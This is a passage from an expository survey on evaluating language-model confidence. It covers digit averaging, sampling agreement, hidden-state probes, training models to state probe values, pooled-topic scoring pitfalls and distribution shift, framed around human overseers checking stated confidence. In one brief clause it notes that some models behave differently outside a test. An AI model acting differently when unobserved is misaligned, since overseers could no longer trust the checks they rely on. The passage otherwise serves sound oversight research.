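Suppose the probabilities for the tens digit are 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7, and those for the units digit are 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0. The tens digit contributes 86 on average and the units digit 4, for an average of 90. This is approximate because the units probabilities are conditional on the tens digit the model wrote.

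The digit averages mainly provide a finer scale. On a set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were given exactly 95%. To reach 98% accuracy on the answers they kept, someone using the written numbers had to set aside 39.7% of all answers, because one cut-off gave 97.9% accuracy and the next gave 98.7%. With the digit averages, setting aside 28.1% was enough. Across four datasets, however, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changed.

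Averaging can't remove overconfidence that is already in the digit probabilities. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on some cases that called for certainty and others that called for doubt. In the cases that called for doubt, the model expressed certainty 14% of the time when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number, where 5 meant certain. Most of the token probability was on "5", so the average would also have been close to 5.

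### Agreement among repeated answers

Sampling agreement avoids the wording problem by comparing meanings:

1. Ask the same question several times, with the randomness in the model's choice of tokens switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning, usually with the help of another language model.
3. Use the largest group's share as the confidence in that group's answer.

If six of ten replies give Glasgow, three give York and one gives Edinburgh, the confidence in Glasgow is 60%. "Glasgow" and "It was Glasgow" count as the same answer.

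Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. With $s_j$ as the share of group $j$, it is

$$H = -\sum_j s_j \ln s_j ,$$

which is 0.90 in the example, 0 if all ten replies agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. It separates cases that agreement treats alike. Six replies for Glasgow and four for York have an entropy of 0.67, while six for Glasgow and four for four other cities have 1.23. However, entropy isn't a probability, so someone has to convert it using graded answers before computing a Brier score.

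Nakkiran and colleagues tested agreement on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Agreement was well calibrated for base models that answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably so for post-trained models or for base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

The explanation extends the argument about the logarithmic score. If a base model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, it could lower its penalty by giving less to every wording of that answer. It can learn to do this only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. This is much harder when the answer follows a long chain of reasoning, because it depends on steps the model hasn't yet written. The argument is partly proved and partly conjecture, but the experiments fit it. Since most assistants now are post-trained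 and many reason before answering, an overseer will probably have to recalibrate the agreement among their repeated samples.

### A probe on the hidden states

A probe takes as its input the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token. For Qwen3-14B the list has 5,120 entries. The probe of Xi and colleagues is a logistic regression:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

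where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. They read $h$ at the last token before the final answer, after the model had finished reasoning. They then fitted $w$ and $b$ on about 10,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions, so that $\hat{p}$ would be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. This is where the 66.5% for the York answer came from.

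Training the probe on the grades already includes a kind of recalibration, so it is a little unfair to compare the probe with raw stated confidence, which has not been adjusted to any grades. Comparing their resolution terms is fairer.

A probe might also learn only that some topics are difficult. Ghosh and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state before the model began to answer, to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. They compared it with a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. At the earliest layer where the probe was useful, it did no better than the word classifier in 9 of 11 cases on factual questions. Xi and colleagues ran a similar check using the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token probability, and their probe did clearly better. Those features leave out the words of the question, so the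 check doesn't show how much of the probe's success comes from recognizing difficult topics.

### Token-level against stated confidence

Whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better seems to depend on whether the model reasons first. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with up to ten options per question. The models were right only 16% to 29% of the time. Their ECE was 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.09 to 0.50 for token probabilities. On four easier datasets, the difference was usually small or favored stated confidence.

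Those token probabilities came from the first token of the reply, before any reasoning. When Qwen3-14B reasoned first, Xi and colleagues found that the average probability of its answer tokens was a worse measure of confidence than the confidence it stated. Across three question sets other than TriviaQA, token-level confidence had an average ECE of 0.695 and AUROC of 0.586, compared with 0.542 and 0.715 for stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports ECEs on mathematics problems of 0.68 to 0.75 for token-level confidence and 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence. Token-level confidence probably does worse because, once the reasoning has named an answer, the model is nearly certain to repeat it, whether or not it is correct.

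### Sampling agreement against stated confidence

On the 842 questions from Ghosh and colleagues, sampling agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence. It also had a better Brier score, despite its higher ECE. Relative to a flat forecast, the skill scores were 0.28 for agreement, 0.25 for the probe and 0.15 for stated confidence.

The low ECE of the stated confidence was calculated after the researchers had converted five verbal labels into probabilities and recalibrated them separately for each combination of model and question set, so it doesn't describe what the models wrote. When the same models gave a number from 0 to 100, they stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, although they were right on only 28% of the 842 questions.

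The third way of eliciting confidence was to let the model answer or pass. A correct answer gained 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p - 2(1-p)$ on average, which is more than passing only if $p$ is above two thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90% or more.

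The three formats barely agreed on which answers were the more certain. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, the correlations were:

- 0.13 between numbers and labels
- 0.25 between labels and the decision to answer or pass
- −0.07 between numbers and that decision

Part of the disagreement arises because the numbers cluster near 100, which leaves little ranking to compare. But the disagreement still means that a reliability or resolution term measured with one format can't be assumed to hold for another. An overseer who changes the wording of the request has to repeat the verification.

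Agreement among repeated samples doesn't always separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. In the classification study with Qwen3-32B, agreement across four samples per item gave an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.661 for the stated confidence. Averaging the stated confidence over the four replies did best, at 0.678. With four samples, the majority's share can take only a few values, and a model choosing between fixed labels may give the same one every time. Agreement is better suited to the setup of Ghosh and colleagues, who used ten samples and open questions.

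### The probe against stated confidence

Xi and colleagues used four sets of factual questions, with 1,000 questions each and ten answers per question. They had trained the probe only on TriviaQA, so the other three sets were new to it. Its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence across all four sets and two models. These are the Murphy terms for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns compare the probe's Brier score with the best that recalibration could have achieved with the stated numbers (uncertainty minus resolution):

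| | Stated: reliability | Stated: resolution | Probe: reliability | Probe: resolution | Stated, recalibrated: Brier | Probe: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.135 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.226 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.066 | 0.076 |

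On the first three sets, the probe is better calibrated than the stated confidence and has two to three times its resolution, so it would still score better if the stated numbers were perfectly recalibrated. The comparison on NQ-open is rougher because 28% of the answers had no readable stated confidence. On SimpleQA, where the model is right about 7% of the time, the probe has almost no resolution and scores worse than a flat forecast, at 0.076 against 0.061. Its ECE there is still almost nine times lower than that of the stated confidence, so a much lower ECE does not guarantee a good forecast.

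The probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. It is much weaker at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Its AUROC on that task was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B, about the same as the 0.637 obtained from how often the model gave each answer. Xi and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each TriviaQA question and chose the one with the highest probe value. The chosen answer was right for 77.8% of questions, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote, although at least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of questions. The probe can therefore help an overseer decide which questions need a reviewer, but it is little better than voting at picking the answer.

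The probe also misses errors that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B each multiple-choice question with its options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong option every time, its stated confidence averaged 0.89 and the probe's estimate averaged 0.67. Sampling agreement misses these errors too, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample gets a perfect agreement score.

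After the move from trivia to mathematics, the probe still ranked answers well but was no longer well calibrated. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model was right 94% of the time. The probe's AUROC was 0.864, well above the 0.638 of the stated confidence, but its ECE was 0.398. Because only 6% of the answers were wrong, overconfidence could account for at most 0.06 of that error, so the probe's values were mostly far too low. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045, largely because the model nearly always stated high confidence and was nearly always right.

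### Training a model to state the probe's value

A probe needs the model's hidden states each time someone uses it. Xi and colleagues avoided this by training the model to write the probe's value as its stated confidence. They sampled 20 replies to each training question and replaced the stated confidence in each reply with the probe's value. In the York reply, 85 became 66, both in the final line and in the reasoning. Another model then filtered out replies whose wording no longer matched the number, such as those with "definitely" next to 35. They trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited replies.

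The table gives averages over the three question sets that played no part in the training:

| Qwen3-14B's stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Recalibrated on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| After training on the share of correct samples | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| After training on the probe's value for each reply | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
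| After training on the probe's average for each question | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| After training with ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

Stating each question set's own base rate as the confidence for every answer would score about 0.17 on average. The correction learned on TriviaQA nearly halved the ECE on the new questions but still scored worse than this baseline. The models trained on the probe's values did better, and they state their confidence as an ordinary written number that any user can read.

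The share of correct samples was a worse training target than the probe's values, which is surprising because it estimates the model's accuracy on a training question more closely. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn the probe's values more easily because those values come from its own hidden states. In a follow-up experiment, most of the benefit of the probe's ranking came from questions that the trained models almost never got right. Models trained on the probe's values learned to state lower confidence on such questions.

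*ConfTuner* (2025) instead uses the model's probability for each possible confidence token, which training penalizes with a version of the Brier score. It had the best AUROC and Brier score in the comparison, but it trains only the final number. When the reasoning also contained a confidence, the final number was more than 20 points away from it in 28% of replies, compared with 0.1% after training on the probe's values. In one ConfTuner reply, the reasoning ended with "maybe around 60%" and the final number was 20. A reviewer who reads both the reasoning and the number would find ConfTuner's output confusing.

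Fine-tuning models to state calibrated confidence can also improve the other signals. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reported that, after this fine-tuning, the Brier score of the average over digit tokens fell from 0.312 to 0.228 on unfamiliar questions.

### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

Miao and Ungar studied why models don't state the good estimates of accuracy that a probe can find in their hidden states. They used three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training one linear probe to predict how often the model would solve a problem and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer (1 would mean the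 same direction and 0 a right angle).

So the hidden states contain an estimate of accuracy, but the stated number seems to draw mainly on something else. Perpendicular probe weights are only limited evidence for this, because any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. Probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated predictions, since the entries of a hidden state vary together. Stated confidence is informative for some models, with an AUROC of 0.825 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA.

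In a second analysis, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a cosine of up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it asked for a confidence and a solution together. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". But their joint prompt asked for the confidence first, and they measured the hidden states before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore came from the request to do both tasks, and the experiment doesn't show how written reasoning affects confidence.

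They also used the probe to correct the stated number. For each problem, they added a multiple of the high-confidence direction to the hidden states, chosen to make the model state roughly what the accuracy probe predicted. ECE on mathematics problems fell from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11. They compared the confidence with the share of 50 attempts that were correct, not with single right or wrong answers, so their Brier scores of 0.02 to 0.04 aren't comparable with the others in this section. The method also takes 50 confidence replies per question.

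### Access, cost and the size of the models tested

| Confidence | Access needed | Cost | Main effect compared with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | No extra text | Often better reliability for direct answers; worse after reasoning |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One more short prompt | Varies by model |
| Average over digits | Token probabilities | Same as a stated number | Finer scale, slightly better ranking |
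| Sampling agreement | Text only | About ten times one answer, for ten samples | Higher resolution on open questions |
| Probe | Hidden states and graded answers | Little once trained | Better reliability and resolution on questions like those it learned from |
| Training on the probe's values | Hidden states and weights for the training, then text only | One training run | Better reliability and resolution |

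Access often determines which of these methods can be used. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations* lists the services for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models among those that don't return token probabilities. Hidden states are available only to a model's developer or to people who run an open model themselves.

This is also why most of the evidence comes from small open models. Ghosh and colleagues used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from a single family, and Xi and colleagues used two models with 8 and 14 billion. The strongest commercial models may well differ, especially in how much their confidence estimates can be improved. On EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence has a skill score of −1.2, so almost any other method would improve on it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.44 on ConfidenceBench, which uses different questions, and that leaves less room for improvement. An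 outside overseer can still test sampling agreement on a commercial model by asking each graded question ten times and comparing the agreement's resolution with that of the stated confidence.

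## Pooling questions of unequal difficulty

A set of graded questions usually mixes topics a model mostly gets right with topics it mostly gets wrong. A model whose confidence depends only on the topic can then score well on resolution, skill and AUROC, even though its confidence within a topic is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Meteorologists have the same problem when they combine forecasts from places with different climates.

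### Two islands with unforecastable weather

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Each day's temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\alpha$ on the first island and $-\alpha$ on the second. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. The forecast probability is the share of values above zero in 100 more random draws from the same island's distribution. These draws are independent of that day's weather, so the forecast is in effect the island's climatology.

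Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of weather on the two islands. The forecasts have no skill on either island separately, but pooling the islands gives a skill score above zero unless the climates are identical, and the score rises as the climates diverge. If a warm day has probability $p$ on the first island and $1-p$ on the second, the pooled skill score is close to $(2p-1)^2$. This is 0.15 for $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.47 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.91 for $\alpha = 2$. The forecasts look good because the pooled score compares them with a flat forecast of 50% on both islands, which ignores the difference in climate. The inflation also makes models harder to compare, since good and mediocre forecasts both score close to 1 when the climates are very different.

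Pooling also gives some places more weight than others. Hamill and Juras showed this with 25 winters of real forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day, at points across the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, a modern name for the measure Gilbert proposed in response to Finley's tornado forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all the points, but about 0.28 when they sorted the points into six climates by how often such rain falls, scored each climate and averaged the results. The pooled score was higher because wet places supply most of the rainy days, and the forecasts were better there.

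### An easy set and a hard set

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. It states 0.9 on every easy question and gets 90 right, and it states 0.1 on every hard question and gets 10 right. (This corresponds to the two islands with $\alpha = 1.28$.)

| | Easy set | Hard set | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
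| Brier | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

The Brier score is 0.09 in all three columns, but the baseline, a flat forecast, scores much worse in the last column. Applying the algebra behind Murphy's identity to the two sets instead of to confidence levels splits the pooled uncertainty of 0.25 into 0.09 within the sets and 0.16 between them. Anyone can get a resolution of 0.16 by stating each set's base rate, and in this example that accounts for all of the model's resolution.

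AUROC splits in a similar way. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. The example has 10,000 such pairs. In 1,800 of them both answers come from the same set and have the same confidence, so AUROC within sets is 0.5. In the other 8,200, the correct answer has the higher confidence 8,100 times, which gives 0.988. The weighted average is $0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.82 \times 0.988 = 0.90$.

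Real question sets can differ almost as much. Qwen3-14B answers 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly, but only about 7% of SimpleQA questions. Someone who pooled equal numbers of both and stated 73% confidence for every TriviaQA question and 7% for every SimpleQA question would get a skill score of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.84 without looking at any answers.

The same effect could explain much of a good score on ConfidenceBench, where a quarter of the questions concern things that nobody could know without having been there. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 guessed on those and got 25% right. Since its overall accuracy was 76%, it must then have got 93% of the rest right. If it had stated 25% confidence on the unanswerable questions and 93% on all the others, its skill score would have been about 0.48, higher than its actual score of 0.44. Recognizing an unanswerable question is valuable, but it is a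 different ability from noticing a mistake on a question that seemed answerable.

When a model attempts each question several times, success rates differ between questions, much as climates differ between places. Bulut found that a measure of problem difficulty, which used nothing from the attempt, predicted which of 192,000 attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would succeed with an AUROC of 0.873. A probe that read the model's state after only four tokens reached 0.849 in a pooled test, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a milder case for one token-level measure, which scored 0.801 across questions and 0.583 within them. About 99% of the correct–wrong pairs came from different questions, so the pooled value of 0.799 did not reveal the measure's weakness within questions. The probe of Xi and colleagues had the same weakness.

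### When knowing the hard topics is enough

Information about topics can still help a reviewer. Suppose someone has time to read 100 of the 200 answers in the example. Choosing at random would catch about 50 of the 100 errors, while reading the answers with 0.1 confidence would catch 90. The model's confidence is therefore useful when the questions aren't labelled by topic. If they are labelled and the reviewer knows the accuracy for each topic, the reviewer can catch the same 90 errors by reading every answer in the hard topic, without using the confidence.

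The other ten errors are among the easy answers, which all have a confidence of 0.9. A reviewer who uses confidence to pick 20 of these to read would catch two errors on average, the same as by picking at random. An organization that used the model only for the easy topic would get no help from its confidence, even though the published AUROC was 0.90.

The right score depends on how the overseer will use the confidence. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) recommends pooled AUROC when people rank answers from all topics together, and a macro-average (the average of the topics' AUROCs) when they rank answers only within each topic.

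### What pooling can hide

Pooling can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model answers questions on four equally large topics and gets half of them right in each. Its confidence is 0.10 for wrong answers and 0.15 for correct ones in the first topic, 0.30 and 0.35 in the second, 0.50 and 0.55 in the third, and 0.70 and 0.75 in the fourth. Confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly within every topic, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.625 because comparisons between topics are no better than chance. Movahhedrad and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one method can beat another in every topic and still lose when the topics are pooled.

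They also found such cases in real data. They compared 35 confidence measures in pairs, using 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four tasks. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one measure performed better than the other on all four tasks but worse on some mixture of them. Some of those mixtures may never occur in practice. All 66 reversals disappeared after they adjusted each measure to have the same distribution of values in every task, but this adjustment also discards any information about which tasks are harder.

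Pooling causes a predictable problem for sampling agreement when questions differ in how many correct answers they have. If someone asks for a headache medicine, a model may alternate between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, so its answers disagree even though they are all correct. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while its average agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The AUROC of agreement was 0.802 on single-answer questions and 0.753 on the full mixture. Part of the drop may come from weaker ranking among the multiple-answer questions, but confidence that falls as accuracy rises must also hurt comparisons between the groups.

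Pooling easy and hard questions can also make miscalibration cancel out. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every answer and is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of an equal number of hard ones. Its pooled accuracy is 80%, so the reliability term is zero, although the model is 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence, so overconfidence grows as questions get harder. Recalibrating on the pooled answers would leave the 80% unchanged, because it matches the pooled accuracy.

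### Differences between topics within one model

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) is the largest comparison by topic, covering 33 models and 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups. Each model stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 over all its answers, 0.889 on applied subjects such as law and medicine, and 0.485 on natural science. Its confidence in science answers was therefore uninformative, which the overall score did not show.

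The science figure rests on only seven errors in 171 answers. Its 95% interval, from about 0.47 to 0.50, understates the uncertainty because resampling can only repeat those seven errors, which presumably all had very high confidence. An eighth error with the lowest confidence in the group would have raised the AUROC to about 0.55. Cacioli warns against relying on any single model's profile. When the questions were randomly split in half, a typical model's six scores on one half had a correlation of only 0.16 with its scores on the other half.

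The averages over all 33 models are more reliable. AUROC was 0.750 on applied subjects, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. The models had their lowest average accuracy on applied subjects, so the hardest topics were not the ones where confidence was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The six groups also differ too little in difficulty to create much skill by themselves. Stating GPT-5.4's accuracy in each group as the confidence for every answer would give a skill score of only 0.014. The method of averaging still affects which model looks better, as these values calculated from Cacioli's results show:

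| AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled | 0.712 | 0.649 |
| Within groups, weighted by correct–wrong pairs | 0.700 | 0.687 |
| Within groups, each group counting equally | 0.657 | 0.695 |

Gemini leads on the pooled score and GPT-5.4 on the macro-average. Most of Gemini's drop from the pooled score to the macro-average comes from the weighting. Its best group, applied subjects, also has the most errors and therefore supplies the most pairs, much as wet places dominate the pooled rain score. GPT-5.4's pooled score is low because its confidence ranks answers from different groups poorly. Each group has so few errors that neither order is certain.

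*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) reports a larger gap within one model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 out of 100 on one confidence task, the best of eight models, and 41 on another, the worst. The two scores measure different things. The first task had 24 questions, and its score depended on the correlation between confidence and correctness, with 50 meaning no correlation. The second had 12 questions and used a Brier score with deductions for confidence that hardly varied. Without the deductions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60 on the second task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.

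Gemini Flash's stated confidence on the second task is still worrying. It stated 100% for eleven answers and 95% for the other, but the grading program marked four of the twelve wrong. One of those four was correct but included a middle initial that the answer key lacked. A rule that sent every answer with a stated confidence below 80% to a reviewer would have sent none. Twelve questions are too few to estimate how often the model fails, but the result is a reason to test its confidence on each kind of task.

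### Comparing models of different accuracy

Accuracy can differ between models as well as between topics, and this affects the Brier score even if the confidence is identical. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the simplest case. If a model states $q$ on every answer and a share $a$ is correct, then

$$\text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q).$$

If two models state 90% confidence on every question, one that is right 80% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.17 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.33. Neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The difference in their scores reflects both how often each model is right and how far its stated 90% is from its actual accuracy.

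Yang and colleagues compared large models with small ones, and models with more reasoning against the same models with less, on five sets of questions. They controlled for accuracy in three ways:

- keeping only questions that both models got right or both got wrong
- reweighting one model's answers so that its accuracy matched the other's
- having both models judge the same candidate answers

In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these changed which model had the lower expected calibration error. Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than ten percentage points.

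These results show that raw rankings are fragile, but a reversal doesn't prove that the raw ranking was wrong, because keeping or weighting answers by whether they were correct can itself create miscalibration. Model B, for example, is perfectly calibrated. Reweighting its answers to lower its overall accuracy from 60% to 40% changes its accuracy to 80% where it states 0.9 and 16% where it states 0.3, which raises its ECE from 0 to 0.125. Yang and colleagues recommend this reweighting as the default, but it is a poor choice for an overseer who wants to know whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

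Having both models judge the same answers avoids this problem, because they then forecast the same events. But the results may not apply to a model's confidence in its own answers.

When models state confidence in their own answers, the skill score adjusts for differences in accuracy, but it needs careful interpretation when accuracy is very high. If every stated probability is off by ten percentage points, the reliability term is 0.01. This lowers the skill score by 0.04 for a model that is right half the time, but by about 1.01 for one that is right 99% of the time.

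### Remedies and the graded answers they need

The simplest remedy is to score each topic separately and report the number of errors in each. For a single number, Hamill and Juras suggest two kinds of stratified score, meaning scores that take account of each group's own base rate:

- **A stratified baseline.** Compare the pooled Brier score with the average score of flat forecasts made separately for each topic. In the easy-and-hard example, the baseline falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and the skill score from 0.64 to zero. Topics with accuracy near 50% still count the most.
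- **An average of the topics' scores.** Calculate skill or AUROC within each topic and then average, weighting by the number of questions. This controls how much each topic counts, but one topic with very few errors can distort the average.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) takes the second approach and weights its four sets of questions equally, because a method can get a high pooled AUROC just by ranking the easiest set first.

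Another option is to choose events that are equally common everywhere. For the two islands, each forecast could be whether the temperature will exceed that island's own median. For language models, the nearest equivalent is to match questions by difficulty. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) does this by comparing models' confidence on questions in African languages with their confidence on hard English questions. Matching shows only how confidence behaves at a given difficulty.

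Hamill and Juras also recommend checking any scoring method on a forecaster who states only the climatology. For a language model, this means replacing each confidence with the model's accuracy on that question's topic and running the same calculation. If the skill score isn't zero, it includes credit for knowing only how accurate the model is on each topic.

All these remedies need more graded answers, and errors are usually scarce. Across Cacioli's 198 combinations of model and subject group, the median number of errors was 20, and 28 combinations had fewer than ten. Claude Opus 4.6 made eight errors on 250 humanities questions, so the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.42 to 0.94. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that four errors per language were too few to assess whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of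 the time needs about 1,000 graded answers to produce 50 errors, so producing 50 errors in each of six topics would take about 6,000.

Small topics also bias the skill score downwards if the base rate is estimated from the answers being scored. With 20 answers, a model that always states its true long-run accuracy on a topic will appear to have a skill of about −0.05, because the observed base rate fits those particular answers slightly better. Estimating the base rate from separate answers avoids this but requires more graded answers. Controlling for accuracy also reduces the number of usable questions. When Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which both models had the same result, they typically retained 78% and in one case only 55%.

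An overseer can reduce the amount of grading by using fewer, broader topics, but this risks mixing easy and hard questions again. Grading harder questions finds errors faster, but the scores then describe the model's confidence only on those questions.

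## When the questions differ from those the confidence was checked on

An overseer grades some of a model's answers, then relies on the model's stated confidence for others. The later questions may be harder or cover different subjects, and some models behave differently outside a test. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. *CALIBER* cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and others for the general warning that confidence can be reliable on familiar data but unreliable on shifted data.

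What a shift does to the three terms depends on what has changed. Model B states 0.9 or 0.3, and on the original questions it was right at exactly those rates. The table shows what three different changes would do to it:

| | Accuracy | Right at 0.9 | Right at 0.3 | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.150 | 0.8125 |
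| More low-confidence answers | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.180 | 0.727 |
| Harder questions | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.8125 |
| Weaker link | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.552 |

### More low-confidence answers

Suppose the new set contains more questions that Model B is unsure about. It now gives 50 of its 200 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other 150 a confidence of 0.3. It is still right on 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, but its overall accuracy falls from 60% to 45%. The reliability term stays at zero because it compares confidence with accuracy at each confidence level, and the two still match at both levels.

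An overseer can still read a stated confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the answer is correct. The Brier score and AUROC both get worse, which could alarm someone who watches only those scores, but they get worse because the model is unsure more often.

If a model is miscalibrated, its reliability term can change when the mix of questions changes. Model C is right 90% of the time when it states 1.0 and 30% of the time when it states 0.8. If three quarters of its answers now carry 0.8, its reliability term rises from 0.13 to 0.19, because the larger of its two calibration errors gets more weight. A recalibration learned on the original questions would still work, since answers given at 0.8 are still right 30% of the time.

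### Harder questions

Now suppose that Model B gets more questions wrong, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. On the original questions, three quarters of its right answers carried 0.9, and so did one eighth of its wrong ones. Keep both shares fixed and let accuracy fall from 60% to 30%. Of 2,000 answers, 600 are then right and 1,400 wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
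|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 | 450 | 175 | 0.72 |
| Confidence 0.3 | 150 | 1,225 | 0.11 |

Both numbers are now too high. About 31% of the answers carry 0.9 and 69% carry 0.3, so the reliability term is

$$0.3125\,(0.9-0.72)^2 + 0.6875\,(0.3-0.109)^2 = 0.035 .$$

The Brier score is $0.035 - 0.080 + 0.210 = 0.165$. AUROC stays at 0.8125 because it depends only on how confidence is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones.

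Resolution falls slightly even though the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. The fall is much larger at very low accuracy. If Model B were right only 7% of the time, which is about Qwen3-14B's accuracy on SimpleQA, its resolution would be 0.012 with the same AUROC. So a drop in resolution doesn't by itself show that confidence has become less informative.

### Correcting for a new base rate

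When only the base rate has changed, one formula corrects every confidence level at once. It uses odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with confidence $v$ is right are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid v)}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid v)} = \frac{\Pr(v \mid \text{right})}{\Pr(v \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{a}{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the base rate. The first factor on the right stays fixed in this case, so moving from an old base rate $a$ to a new one $a'$ gives

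$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)} .$$

For Model B, the base-rate odds fall from $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ to $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$, so every set of odds is multiplied by 2/7.

- Confidence 0.9 has odds of 9. These become 18/7, which is a probability of 18/25, or 0.72.
- Confidence 0.3 has odds of 3/7. These become 6/49, which is a probability of 6/55, or 0.11.

The correction recovers the observed accuracies and lowers the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.130. It starts from calibrated confidences, so anyone using it on a model like C should recalibrate on the original questions first.

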